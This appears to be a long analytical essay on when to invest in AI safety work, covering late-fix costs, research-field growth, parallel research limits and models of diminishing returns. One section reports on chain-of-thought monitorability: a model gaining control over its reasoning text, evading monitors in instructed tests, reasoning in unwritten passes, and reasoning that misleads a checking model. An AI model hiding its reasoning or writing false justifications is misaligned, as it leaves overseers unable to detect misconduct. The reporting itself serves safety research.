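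There is less evidence for the rule than its popularity suggests. In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016) traced nearly all the citations they found back to Boehm's book or his related work. They identified only nine sources with data from real projects, and researchers could no longer check much of that data. A later article listed nine "studies" of the effect, but only Boehm's book used data from real projects. Others used invented examples.

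Menzies and colleagues then tested the rule on 171 projects from 2006 to 2014, carried out by 45 organisations in six countries. Developers logged their working time in minutes and recorded when each error entered the project and when they removed it. The researchers divided the time spent on each review or test by the number of errors it removed. This gave the following median times per error:

| When the error entered | Minutes at the earliest check | Minutes at the latest check |
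|---|---|---|
| Before development | 10 | 11 |
| Planning | 8 | 24 |
| Requirements | 13 | 24 |
| Design | 11 | 14 |
| Coding | 10 | 16 |

Only the increase for planning errors passed the researchers' statistical tests. The longest fix times sometimes came before the end. Requirements errors took a median of 33 minutes to fix in integration testing, when developers combine their code with other people's, but 24 minutes in the later system tests. Even for the slowest tenth of fixes, times increased at most about threefold.

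These results are strong evidence against a universal 100-fold rise, but they don't rule out a smaller one. Fix times varied so much that the tests could easily have missed a real doubling. The typical project was small, with about six people working for two months, and the data covered only work before delivery to customers. Every team used the same management method, developed by the employer of two of the researchers. The researchers did not separate serious errors from trivial ones, and about a quarter of the fixes were to documentation.

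Menzies and colleagues suggest that the old rule may still hold for the basic architecture of a large system. They compare it to an aircraft carrier, whose overall design is very expensive to change even if engineers can keep revising its radar displays. As in the reactor case, the cost of correcting a mistake late depends on how many other decisions rely on it.

Better tools can also make late changes easier. Programmers in the 1970s used punch cards, while later ones could revise and test code quickly. Someone who cannot yet tell which decisions are wrong can do useful early work by making later corrections easier.

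### Keeping an AI system's reasoning readable

Many AI models write out intermediate reasoning, which researchers call a chain of thought, before they act or answer. Overseers, often other AI systems, can read it for signs of misconduct, such as a plan to cheat on a test. A chain of thought is more monitorable when overseers can use it to detect misconduct more reliably.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and several other organisations, explains why this form of oversight works. Most leading models use an architecture called the Transformer, in which information passes upward through a series of layers before the model produces each piece of text. Information can return to the lower layers only through the text the model has already written, so a long enough chain of reasoning has to pass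 through that text. On easier tasks, models often write their reasoning down even when they do not need to, but overseers cannot rely on them doing so.

The researchers warned that several ordinary development choices could make the text less useful. If training rewards only correct answers, the reasoning may drift away from readable English. If it rewards reasoning that looks acceptable, the text may no longer reflect how the model reaches its decisions. New architectures could let models do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

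Korbak and colleagues wanted developers to measure monitorability, publish the results and take them into account when choosing an architecture. If monitorability fell during training, developers could return to an earlier version of the model. The researchers did not ask developers to promise to preserve monitorability unconditionally, because some training on the reasoning itself might make models safer.

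In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported the first results and described models' weak control over their reasoning text as reassuring. A model that cannot control this text will find it harder to hide something from an overseer.

Six months later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was less monitorable than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over its reasoning text and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. In one test, described in Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*, researchers told models to alter their reasoning in particular ways. On reasoning of moderate length, GPT-5.5 Thinking complied in 1.7% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and Astra in 60.9%.

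These figures measure a model's ability to hide its reasoning, which it may not try to use. OpenAI said its evidence of evasion came largely from tests in which researchers instructed Astra to evade monitoring. It found no sign that Astra hid messages inside ordinary-looking text. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. Astra therefore appears to behave better, but its overseers have less insight into why.

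The change in architecture was the most controversial part. Kahn (2026) reports in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model* that part of Astra sends information through the same group of layers several times before producing text. Some of the reasoning in those extra passes never appears in words. Studies have found that models using this method can match ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing, which gives companies a strong reason to use it.

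Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who co-wrote the 2025 paper, said the company had limited the method to keep the reasoning legible. He expected monitoring to become harder for reasons unrelated to architecture. Several safety experts told Kahn that they worried less about Astra than about the precedent, because competitors might take the method further.

Pachocki co-wrote OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), which partly supports his view. The researchers found that models reasoned better without a written chain of thought when initial training made them better at predicting text, and that some architectural changes had the same effect. Rewarding success in later training and training on text from other models could both give models more control over what they write. The researchers expect monitorability to fall as models become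 more capable, though they call their two measures imperfect. According to Inc. Russia, models with more control did not always evade monitors more successfully.

### What early action could have changed

An industry standard in 2025 could have limited architectures that hide reasoning before Astra set a precedent. Daniel Kokotajlo called for a standard on monitorability after the news about Astra, and said it would need careful technical specifications and political will. A rule on architecture alone would not have stopped the other causes of the decline in monitorability. Companies would also have had to give up large savings to follow it, which they are unlikely to do unless their competitors do the same.

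Measurement was easier to get right early, and it has already been useful. Without results from older models, nobody could have seen how sharply Astra differed from them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company now evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment, much as the 2025 paper recommended. But the 2025 paper did not say how far monitorability could fall before a developer should stop. A limit agreed in 2025 would have made the September result a basis for deciding whether to release the model.

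The choice is still open, unlike the choice of reactor after companies had built dozens of them. AI companies replace their models often, and OpenAI could use less of the new method in its next model if it accepted higher computing costs. Inc. Russia reports that OpenAI's researchers have found that a smaller model with a long chain of thought can sometimes match a larger one with a short chain. The smaller model is easier to monitor but needs more computing.

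Some of the damage may be reversible through training. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a method that rewards reasoning text for being informative about the model's final output. The method improved monitorability in all three test models, whose reasoning had become less monitorable, in one case because training had compressed it and in another because the model had been trained against a monitor. This is encouraging for damage caused by training, but it does not show that the method can recover reasoning that an architecture never puts into words.

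Readable reasoning does not always help an overseer either. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) (roughly, "AI writes false justifications for its own answers") describes a British government test in which one AI model checked records of another's violations. The checking model missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. The number of records is not public, and other researchers have found cases where the reasoning helped. Still, a convincing explanation can mislead an overseer, so preserving readable reasoning is worth less without better ways to check it.

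Changing course also depends on people inside the companies. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who had all co-written the 2025 paper. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* reports that they had been raising concerns about keeping AI systems legible. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information and that it did not dismiss them for raising safety concerns. The researchers dispute this. Whichever side is right, OpenAI has lost three people who knew the problem well and were pressing it to change course.

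Nobody in 2014 could have campaigned usefully for readable chains of thought, because the models that write them did not exist. By July 2025 researchers understood both the benefit and the main threats to it, and 14 months later a leading company released a model with lower monitorability. People understood the danger while change was still fairly easy, so lack of knowledge was a smaller obstacle than Collingridge's dilemma would suggest, and smaller than competition and the cost of computing.

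## Building the research community first, and the limits of adding people late

Ord's case for capacity building relies on its flexibility. He names political influence, advocates, money and earning potential as resources that people can later put toward whatever matters most, so nearsightedness about future needs does them less harm. If people prepare for the wrong risk, a paper they wrote about it may be worthless, but a mathematician who trained because of it can still work on the right one. Long before any AI model wrote a chain of thought, people could train researchers, win the trust of officials and raise money, all of which would still have been useful when the problem of keeping chains of thought readable appeared.

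Ord distinguished self-improvement from growth. Self-improvement is a lasting gain in what a person or organisation can do, such as a degree, better time management or political influence, and it needs little upkeep. He thought reducing the risk of collapse was a particularly important form of self-improvement for an organisation.

A movement's growth compounds, so Ord thought an extra hour of early movement building "could very well produce a hundred extra hours of labour" later. Invested money also compounds, but usually at only a few percent a year.

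Ord expected growth to end eventually. If a charity raises its yearly income from $10,000 to $1 million and then stays there, its income grows exponentially only during the climb. He suggested treating a gain like this as self-improvement if the charity will spend most of its life at the higher level.

### What compound growth is worth

If a field of 100 people grows by 20% a year because its members recruit new ones, it will have about 3,800 people after 20 years. One extra person today would make the field 1% larger in every later year, which is about 38 more people after 20 years.

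The extra work adds up to 1 + 1.2 + 1.2² and so on for 20 terms, or about 187 person-years. If finding the extra person took someone a year, that one year of recruitment produced all of this work. The total passes 100 after about 17 years, so Ord's figure is reasonable if fast growth lasts that long.

The gain shrinks quickly under less favourable assumptions:

| Situation | Extra person-years from one extra recruit |
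|---|---|
| 20 years of growth at 20% | 187 |
| The same, but the field stops growing at 1,000 people | 48 |
| The same, but each year 10% of the extra people leave | 46 |
| Only 5 years remain | 7.4 |
| Only 5 years remain, and each new person trains for 2 years | 3.6 |

The second row assumes that only 1,000 people would ever join, so the extra recruit doesn't change the field's final size. A 1% boost only brings the growth curve forward by about 20 days. In the third row, the extra group grows by only 8% a year. If a sixth of its members left each year, it would never grow.

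Even the last row shows more than three years of work for one year of recruiting. But that depends on the recruiter finding, within a year, a full-time researcher who would never have joined otherwise. If someone else would have recruited the same person two years later, most of the gain disappears. The total also leaves out diminishing returns, which Cotton-Barratt's growth model includes.

### The haste consideration

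Two years before Ord's essay, Matt Wage made a stronger claim about early recruitment in *The haste consideration* (2012). He wrote it for 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to effective altruists, people who try to do as much good as they can with their time and money.

Wage compared two ways someone might spend her life. In the first, she does nothing altruistic for two years and then spends the rest of her life improving the world. In the second, she spends those two years persuading one other person to work on improving the world, and then does nothing altruistic herself. If the recruit is at least as effective as she is and would otherwise have done nothing altruistic, the second life does at least as much good as the first. Her next two years could therefore be worth more than all her later years together.

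Many people object that she might have gone on to recruit ten people in the first life. Wage replied that the recruit in the second life would then do something at least as good, because he is at least as effective as she is. This is true by definition, so the argument depends entirely on whether she can find such a person within two years. Wage thought most people could if they were strategic.

If everyone managed this, the movement would double every two years, or grow 41% a year. That rate wasn't absurd in 2012. Nine years later, in *How the Haste Consideration turned out to be wrong*, Ryan Carey estimated that the movement had grown more than 50% a year around 2010, but only about 10% a year by 2018–2020. At 10%, doubling takes more than seven years. He had seen similar patterns in AI safety.

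Carey's main explanation is that a movement levels off once its ideas have reached the people who are open to them. Ord had raised this possibility in a comment on Wage's essay, writing that if only four people are interested, one might be able to convince them all early or all later. Individual recruiters also run out of easy prospects. Carey had the most success with close friends from school and a local discussion group, and his later recruiting achieved less than his direct work.

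Carey therefore advised students not to spend too long on recruitment. His rough guess was a month of full-time effort for some and a year for others. The best students might do more good by preparing to become distinguished academics or policymakers. Wage, by contrast, had counted years spent only on study as a major drawback of a career. Carey's advice is closer to Ord's view of self-improvement, and it is better for someone with decades ahead of her. For someone who expects the danger in five years, a long degree has the drawback Wage described.

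Carey's experience also weakens Ord's claim that recruits can later work on whatever matters most. The movement had told its members that their role was to help answer a question and not to adopt a fixed ideology. Their habits still became hard to change, and when leaders changed priorities, members complained that the new message did not represent them.

A commenter replied that recruitment can still be the better choice. Suppose a year of recruiting produces two years of work by other people. The recruiter then finds a cause ten times as valuable as the old one, and only a quarter of her recruits follow her to it. Those recruits do half a year of work on the new cause, which is worth five years on the old one. Recruiting would match a year of direct work on the old cause even if only 5% of recruits followed.

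Carey said the reply had changed his thinking a lot, but he still considered recruitment a poor way to deal with uncertainty. He thought that recruits change their views only a little, and that recruiters harden their own views and lose time for thinking. Neither he nor the commenter had measured how many people switch, which would settle the matter. Ord's argument is more reliable for money than for people, and more reliable for people who join with a broadly useful skill than for those who join because they believe in one plan.

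### What fast growth can damage

A movement whose members only recruit more members gives people little reason to join. Ord accepted this in his comment on Wage's essay, and thought an organisation would persuade more people if it spent a large part of its time, maybe half, on the work it exists to do. The best balance therefore includes a lot of direct work even when growth is the main aim.

Growth can also be too fast. Ord warned that rapid growth could add noise to a movement, change its core values or make it more likely to collapse. Newcomers learn a field's standards from experienced members, and there are five existing members for each newcomer when the field grows by 20% in a year, but only one when it doubles. People who run training programmes can limit the damage by turning away some applicants, which also slows growth.

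The most serious objection is that people who hear that AI could be extremely dangerous also hear that it could be extremely powerful, and some of them then start AI companies. According to Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, Elon Musk and Sam Altman co-founded OpenAI in 2015 partly in response to Google's purchase of DeepMind, which they said put AI under dangerous corporate control. Dario Amodei left OpenAI in 2021 and co-founded Anthropic as a more safety-focused company. Both companies now build some of the world's most capable AI systems.

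Nobody knows how much later those systems would have arrived without either company. Google and others were already working on AI, and both companies employ safety researchers who might not have found similar jobs elsewhere. But calculations that count only recruits leave out the possible harm from AI systems arriving sooner. Publicity about how powerful AI will become risks more of this harm than, say, training a few people who already work on AI to test systems for dangerous behaviour.

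### How large the field has become

Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) gives the fullest count of people working on AI safety. It counts full-time equivalents, so two half-time workers count as one. McAleese had estimated about 300 in technical research in 2022 and another 100 in non-technical work such as policy and advocacy. By September 2025 his estimates were about 600 technical and 500 non-technical.

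He listed organisations, visited their websites to estimate their staff, and fitted curves to the totals from 2010 onward. Technical staff grew by 21% a year, so the 20% in the example above is close to the real rate. Growth was slow until about 2020 and then rapid. Non-technical staff grew by roughly 30% a year, although a straight line fits those figures well too.

The growth rates are rough. McAleese assumed that each organisation had always employed as many people as it did in 2025, which exaggerates the field's early size and makes its growth look slower. His separate estimates for 2022 and 2025 imply that technical staff grew by 26% a year, though some of that growth may reflect a more complete list in 2025.

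Critics said the count was too low for some groups and too high for others. A member of the Center for Human-Compatible AI said it listed 10 people in his group, but he estimated 18. He also thought it missed many Chinese groups and academics who work on safety outside organisations labelled as safety organisations. Someone at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence said perhaps a quarter of the 25 people listed there worked on the most relevant questions. Another commenter thought growth already seemed to be levelling off in 2025. McAleese replied that the year was not over, so the count was missing organisations that would open in its last months.

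The count is probably too low for the large companies. Mint asked the business intelligence firm Glass.ai to search public sources for safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. It found 373 among more than 11,000 employees, or about 3%. McAleese's lists include only 105 people at the first three companies and none at xAI. Glass.ai used a broader definition that included work such as preventing harm to users' mental health. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic said even Glass.ai's estimate was too low but declined to give their own figures.

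The timing of the field's growth suggests that early recruiters were not responsible for most of it. About three-quarters of the technical organisations on McAleese's list opened after 2020, when AI systems were becoming much more impressive. Many of their staff might have become interested without any earlier movement. If so, a 1% boost in 2014 did not leave the field 1% larger in 2025. The early community may still have mattered in ways that a headcount doesn't measure, such as by giving newcomers problems to work on and people to learn from.

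Only three of the 70 organisations on the technical list had closed, all in 2024. One was the Future of Humanity Institute, where Ord wrote his essay. Another was MIRI's technical research, though MIRI continues as an advocacy organisation. Closures do not show how many people left the field, since staff often move to another group.

### Whether Ord's advice still favours capacity building

The decade that Ord set aside for capacity building ended in 2024. He expected the best career advice to change over time, from movement building or course setting to gathering flexible resources and then to specialist technical work. That order assumed a long wait, so the choice among them should depend more on how much time is left than on what year it is.

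If someone spends 2027 recruiting a researcher who then trains for two years, the recruit starts useful work in 2030 and makes up for the year spent recruiting by the end of 2030. If AI takes over AI research in 2027 or 2028, as the AI Futures Project now thinks likely, the recruit may contribute nothing in time. If the danger comes in 2050, the recruit could work for 20 years and train others.

Some capacity building works much faster. A manager who lets a good research team work without interruptions may see results within weeks, and an experienced engineer who changes jobs needs less training than a student. The kind of capacity in short supply has also changed. By one unpublished estimate, 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish AI safety research fellowships in 2026, roughly twice McAleese's count of the whole field a year earlier. Many of these programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants.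 More publicity would mainly add applicants, while more supervisors and jobs would let more of these people do research.

For most people who already have the skills, Ord's reasoning now favours direct work. Nearsightedness is a smaller problem now that the systems under study exist, and growth in the community has fewer years to compound. But Ord argues in *Broad Timelines* that nobody can pin down when AI will transform the world, and that this uncertainty matters even more for the community's whole portfolio of work than for one person's choice. Some people should therefore keep training students who will be ready only in the 2030s, even if most should not.

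### Why late recruits may not help

Ord's remaining reason for starting early is serial depth, meaning that some work can't begin until earlier work is finished. He compared it to building a skyscraper, where nobody can build the tenth storey before the ninth.

Software managers know a version of the problem as Brooks's law, which holds that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Fred Brooks stated it in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), having managed the development of an operating system at IBM and delayed it further by adding programmers when it fell behind. New programmers need training, which takes time from those who already understand the code. They also need to coordinate with everyone else. Ten people form 45 pairs who may need to talk, and 100 people form 4,950.

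Suppose ten programmers have three months of work left, or 30 person-months. Their manager adds five people who need three months of training, and each newcomer takes up half of one programmer's time. During those three months the team completes 22.5 person-months of work. All 15 people then finish the remaining 7.5 in half a month, so the project ends two weeks later than it would have without the new people. If six months of work had remained, adding the same five people would have ended the project two weeks earlier.

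Brooks called his law an "outrageous oversimplification". It doesn't apply to work that divides easily, such as cleaning hotel rooms, and managers can weaken its effect by splitting a program into parts that separate teams can write. In a research field, unlike a single project, newcomers can also start their own projects. But if many people join AI safety in the last year before the arrival date, the most experienced researchers may spend much of that year teaching them.

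### How much a crowd of researchers can produce

Economists have tried to measure the same effect for research as a whole. Jones and Williams (1999), in *Too Much of a Good Thing?*, call it "stepping on toes". In their model, the rate of new discoveries depends on research effort raised to a power between 0 and 1. Doubling the effort would double the rate at a power of 1, but raise it by only 41% at a power of 0.5. They attribute this to duplication, which can be accidental, as when two researchers find the same improvement to inkjet printers, or deliberate, as when companies race for a patent.

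A power of 0.5 means that yearly output is the square root of the number of researchers. Ten people produce 3.16 units a year, or 31.6 units in ten years. A hundred people working for one year provide the same 100 person-years of labour but produce only 10 units. The field would need 1,000 people to match the smaller team's ten-year output in a single year.

Sequeira and Neves (2020), in *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, combined many published estimates of the exponent on research effort and found an average of about 0.2. With that exponent, a country would need 32 times the research effort to double its rate of discovery. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of methods, interprets the result as a sign that people cannot easily do research in parallel.

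| Power | 10 people for 10 years | 100 people for 1 year | People needed to match the first team in 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 units | 100 units | 100 |
| 0.5 | 31.6 units | 10 units | 1,000 |
| 0.2 | 15.8 units | 2.5 units | 1,000,000 |

The last figure is a reason not to apply 0.2 directly to a small field. Sequeira and Neves found some evidence of publication bias, and the estimates varied with the method and with how researchers measured effort. The average was higher when they measured effort by labour, the closest measure to the number of people in AI safety. The estimates also come from economic data, often on whole countries with many thousands of researchers. A field of a thousand people has more unexplored questions per person, so its power is probably higher.

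Duplication may not be the main cause either. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reports that, in one set of new research keywords, 5.6% were introduced by more than one paper in the same year. Clancy considers 2–3% a more plausible rate of independent discovery, partly because some of those papers share an author. These counts miss researchers who drop a project when a rival publishes first. Even so, if exact duplication is this rare, most of a strong effect would have to come from something else, such as training, coordination or waiting for earlier results.

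### How many years ahead to start

Ord had doubts about serial depth because he did not know how long the necessary sequence of research was. The business examples he had seen involved a couple of years at most. He also did not know how to compare the benefit of an early start with the risk of working on the wrong problem.

The square-root example gives a rough answer to the second question. The early team's 31.6 units are worth more than the late crowd's 10 unless the team wastes over 68% of its effort. If early research is only a tenth as valuable as later research, as Ord guessed, the team produces about 3 useful units and the crowd does better. But his guess was about research done decades before the danger. A team that works throughout the last ten years will spend much of its time closer to the danger than that, so it should waste less.

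A similar calculation shows when a growing field should move from recruitment to research. Suppose everyone recruits at first, which makes the field grow by 20% a year, and then everyone switches to research until the arrival date. Under the square-root rule, one more year of recruiting increases the output of every later year by about 9.5% but takes away a year of research, so it raises total output only if at least 12 years remain. With 20 years to go, the best plan is to recruit for nine years and do research for 11, which produces 79 units, compared with 63 if everyone does research from the start.

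The best time to switch from recruitment to research depends heavily on how well people can work in parallel. If output is proportional to the number of researchers (a power of 1), recruitment is worthwhile until about six years before the arrival date. At a power of 0.2, where extra people add much less, research should start about 28 years ahead. Under the square-root rule, research should start about 11 years ahead, which would favour research now for any arrival date before the late 2030s and further recruitment if the date is 2050. With a growth rate of 10%, that start would move to about 21 years ahead. The calculation treats growth as guaranteed and ignores nearsightedness, which favours a later start. It also separates recruitment from research, although real fields do both at once.

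### Research that has a minimum length

All these calculations assume that enough people could finish the work in any length of time, however short. Trammell (2026) argues that this is implausible in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. No number of today's engineers with today's tools can double a factory's productivity in ten minutes. They have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. At any moment, there is a limit to how much research effort can be used productively.

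Trammell, head of economics at the research organisation Epoch AI, is mainly concerned with AI systems that could supply huge amounts of research labour. He thinks that in the past a shortage of researchers has usually held technology back more than this limit has. The same is probably true of today's small AI safety field, at least for experiments on existing systems. He also notes that tools can raise the limit. For example, a simulator accurate enough to replace tests on the factory floor would let engineers run many tests at once. Safety researchers who build shared software for experiments are doing early work of this kind, which will make late recruits more useful.

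Nate Soares, who then led MIRI, applied the distinction to AI safety in 2022. He thought many people could observe the behaviour of existing AI systems at the same time, but that developing the right concepts for thinking about minds was much more sequential. He compared this conceptual research to Einstein's work on general relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry. He thought such advances require someone to spend years rethinking a subject, and that a field sometimes needs a new generation before it can drop a bad idea.

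In his simplified example, making advanced AI safe takes 1,000 person-years of research. People can do 900 of them in parallel, in blocks of five years. The other 100 consist of four parts, each of which takes 25 years no matter how many people work on it. Suppose the technology is 26 years away. A project that completed all 900 parallel years but brought the technology two years closer would be a disaster, because nobody could finish the remaining parts in 24 years.

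Soares used this to criticise people who justify advancing AI by the safety research it makes possible. It is also relevant to the objection that publicity about AI risk speeds up AI. Under the square-root rule, a ten-person team that loses one of its ten years can make up for it by growing to about 12 people. But if the essential research takes a minimum number of years, and the lost year leaves too few, no amount of recruitment can make up for it.

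He did not claim to have measured the 25 years, and the comparison with general relativity may be misleading, because much useful engineering takes shorter sequences of steps than the great conceptual changes that historians remember. Learning from human preferences, for example, went from simulated robots to ChatGPT in about five years. If the sequences that matter are that short, people who start now could finish before 2032, and more researchers would help with the parts that they can do in parallel.

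If Soares's number is about right, even the forecasts with the latest dates for AGI leave too little time. A 25-year programme that started today would end in 2051, a year after the Forecasting Research Institute panel's median for AGI. Researchers would have had to start the slowest work before there was a large community, as the few people in agent foundations did around 2014. Their programme would finish around 2039 if they chose the right problem, but they had to choose it when they could test almost none of their ideas.

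## Diminishing returns when the arrival date is uncertain

The calculations so far treated the arrival date as known, but Cotton-Barratt's 2015 models treat it as uncertain. He argued that an extra hour of work helps more if AI arrives soon, because people will have done less by then. How much more depends on how quickly returns diminish, so his models need an assumption about that.

### Why each doubling might help equally

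A government can estimate the cost of giving every child a laptop by multiplying the price by the number of children. Nobody can estimate the work needed to write a precise description of human values in the same way. In an earlier essay for the Global Priorities Project, *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, Cotton-Barratt assumes that such a problem takes a fixed amount of work to solve and that any less achieves nothing. Since people don't know that amount in advance, they can only estimate the chance that a given amount of work will be enough.

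Suppose researchers think that making AI safe will take between 10 and 10 million person-years and have no idea where in that range the answer lies. They give each of the six orders of magnitude (10 to 100, 100 to 1,000 and so on) a one-in-six chance. A hundred person-years of work then has a 17% chance of being enough, and a thousand has a 33% chance. Returns are logarithmic, so each doubling of the total adds about 5 percentage points (log 2 ÷ log 1,000,000), whether from 100 to 200 person-years or from 100,000 to 200,000.

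In general, if a is the smallest plausible difficulty, b the largest and x the total work, the chance of success is ln(x/a) ÷ ln(b/a). One extra unit adds about 1 ÷ (x × ln(b/a)), so its marginal value is proportional to 1/x. An extra person-year matters only if everyone else's work would have fallen short by less than a year. That becomes less likely as the total grows:

| Total work (person-years) | Chance of success | Chance that one more person-year makes the difference |
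|---|---|---|
| 100 | 17% | 1 in 1,400 |
| 1,000 | 33% | 1 in 14,000 |
| 10,000 | 50% | 1 in 140,000 |
| 100,000 | 67% | 1 in 1.4 million |

This model is for people who know very little about how difficult the problem is. Cotton-Barratt's rough test is whether they would assign more than 30% probability to any single tenfold range of difficulty. If so, they know enough to use their own estimate instead. Narrowing the model's full range from six orders of magnitude to three doubles the value of each hour, but that value still falls as 1/x.

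Failure is also evidence that the problem is hard. If 1,000 person-years have not solved it, the two easiest ranges are ruled out and the other four have a 25% probability each, so doubling the work to 2,000 person-years would add 7.5 percentage points to the chance of success. This assumes that researchers would recognise a solution if they had one. In AI safety they might not, because an unsafe system could behave well until it became powerful.

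A whole field of separate problems can show the same pattern. Cotton-Barratt assumes that the problems' difficulty spans several orders of magnitude and that harder problems are no more valuable on average. Solving ten problems of difficulty 100 then takes ten times as much work as solving ten of difficulty 10, for the same benefit. He finds roughly logarithmic returns whether researchers start with the best-value problems, start with the easiest or work on all of them at once.

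The logarithmic rule is less accurate near the end of a field. In one of his examples, there are 100 problems, each 5% harder than the last, and researchers work on all of them in parallel. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 units of work reduces the value of an extra unit by a factor of 1.4, compared with 2 under the logarithmic rule. With 200 such problems, the factor is 1.9. The rule can also fail near the start of a field, or when one discovery is worth far more than the next best.

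### Where the assumption breaks down

Some projects need a minimum amount of work to succeed. If a safety programme includes 1,000 units of routine work as well as a research problem of unknown difficulty, doubling the work done from 100 to 200 units achieves nothing. Returns are then S-shaped, with little benefit at first and much more later. There may also be a slow method that is certain to succeed after 100,000 units of work. The chance of success then jumps to 100% at that point, and further work is worthless.

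The problem may also be impossible to solve. When a reader raised this possibility, Cotton-Barratt replied that the model assumes a solution exists, and that anyone who doubts this should multiply the result by the probability that one does. A 50% chance that the problem is impossible therefore halves the value of every hour of work. This adjustment affects the comparison between soon and later scenarios only if the problem is more likely to be impossible in one of them.

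A single total also doesn't show which ideas people have tried. In *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*, Nicholas Wu models someone who divides a fixed amount of effort among approaches of unknown quality. A failure could mean that the approach is bad or that the problem is hard, and the best strategy is to alternate between trying new approaches and returning to old ones. The thousandth person-year could therefore be worth more than the rule predicts if the first 999 went into one bad idea.

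### Why being early is not enough

Diminishing returns alone do not favour early work. In the comments on the Global Priorities Project's copy of Ord's essay, one reader suggested that people who start early do a larger fraction of the total work and so may contribute more. Another replied that early workers also take the easiest problems and leave harder ones to later workers, so the two effects cancel.

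The reply is correct if people know the arrival date. If AI will arrive in exactly 50 years and researchers do 10 units of work a year, the total will be 500. An extra unit makes it 501 whether someone does it in the first year or the last.

But the first reader thought AI might arrive in either 10 years or 50. Suppose each is equally likely, and researchers will have done 100 units of work by the first date and 500 by the second. If an extra unit is worth 1/x, where x is the total done by the time AI arrives, then a unit added this year is worth ½ × 1/100 + ½ × 1/500, or 0.006. A unit added in year 20 counts only if AI arrives in year 50, so it is worth ½ × 1/500, or 0.001.

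The early unit is therefore worth six times as much. Without diminishing returns it would be worth only twice as much, because the late unit comes too late in half the cases. The other factor of three arises because less total work is done if the technology arrives soon. Nobody can add to that total after year 10, which is why Cotton-Barratt thinks people working today are in a privileged position to reduce early risks.

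This example assumes that the same work is equally useful at both dates, but people often have to choose which date to work for. In a comment on *Report—Allocating risk mitigation across time*, the post announcing the 2015 report, a reader asked what work would help if AI arrives soon. The reply suggested studying the designs most likely to produce AI soon, finding ways to contain a dangerous system, and collecting good data on human values in case AI could easily learn from them. It acknowledged that all of this might turn out to be useless.

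### The first model

Cotton-Barratt's first model compares an hour aimed at the soon scenario with an hour aimed at the later one. It assumes that the extra hour does not affect how much work anyone else does. The ratio of their values is the product of three other ratios:

value of soon work ÷ value of later work = (chance of soon ÷ chance of later) × (relevance of soon work ÷ relevance of later work) × (total later resources ÷ total soon resources)

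Relevance is the usefulness of work done today relative to work done just before AI arrives, so it accounts for nearsightedness. The last ratio has the later scenario in the numerator because an hour of work is worth less when more people will work on the same problem. The totals include future work, but the model ignores the possibility that AI takes more than 70 years to arrive.

For the inputs, he asked researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute for their guesses:

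| Ratio | Guesses | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of soon ÷ chance of later | Eight, from 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
| Relevance of soon work ÷ relevance of later work | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3 | 1.5 |
| Total later resources ÷ total soon resources | 1.4, 5, 10, 20, 30 | 10 |
| Past work on later ÷ past work on soon (second model only) | 1, 1.5, 3, 6.5, 10 | 3 |

Multiplying the medians gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so an hour aimed at the soon scenario was worth about three times as much as an hour aimed at the later one, even though AI was four to five times as likely to come later.

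The result depends mostly on the guess that the later problem would receive ten times as many resources. If it received only three times as many, the two kinds of work would be almost equally valuable. Combining the lowest guesses makes later work about eight times as valuable as soon work (a soon-to-later ratio of 0.12). Combining the highest makes soon work 153 times as valuable as later work.

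Cotton-Barratt also warns against comparing only average totals, because the value of an extra unit of work depends on the average of 1/x, where x is the total amount of work. Suppose a problem is equally likely to receive 100 units of work or 1,900. The average total is 1,000, but an extra unit is worth about five times as much as it would be if the total were certain to be 1,000. Most of its value comes from the case where few other people help. People can predict the next few years of research funding better than the next 50, so comparing averages probably understates the value of later work.

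### When today's work brings in more work

In the second model, each field grows exponentially because existing work attracts more. If someone increases the total work on a problem by 1%, the total stays 1% higher until AI arrives. Under logarithmic returns, that extra 1% adds the same amount to the chance of success whatever the total is (about 0.07 percentage points in the example with six orders of magnitude). The value of extra work therefore depends on how much has already been done, not on the arrival date. One more unit increases the total by 1% if the problem has received 100 units, and by a third of 1% if it has received 300.

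The value ratio is then the chance ratio times the ratio of past work on the later problem to past work on the soon one. The median guesses give 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so an hour of work on the later problem is worth about one and a half times an hour on the soon one. The full range of guesses gives value ratios from 0.17 to 17.

To see why the models disagree, suppose people have done 100 units of work on the soon problem and 300 on the later one, and that these totals will reach 1,000 and 10,000 by the arrival date. These figures match the median guesses. In the first model, an extra unit today is still one unit when AI arrives. In the second, it grows with its field, to 10 units for the soon problem or 33 for the later one. The later problem's longer period of growth makes up for much of its larger total. The second model also leaves out relevance. Including the median relevance of 1.5 would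 make the ratio 0.99, almost a tie.

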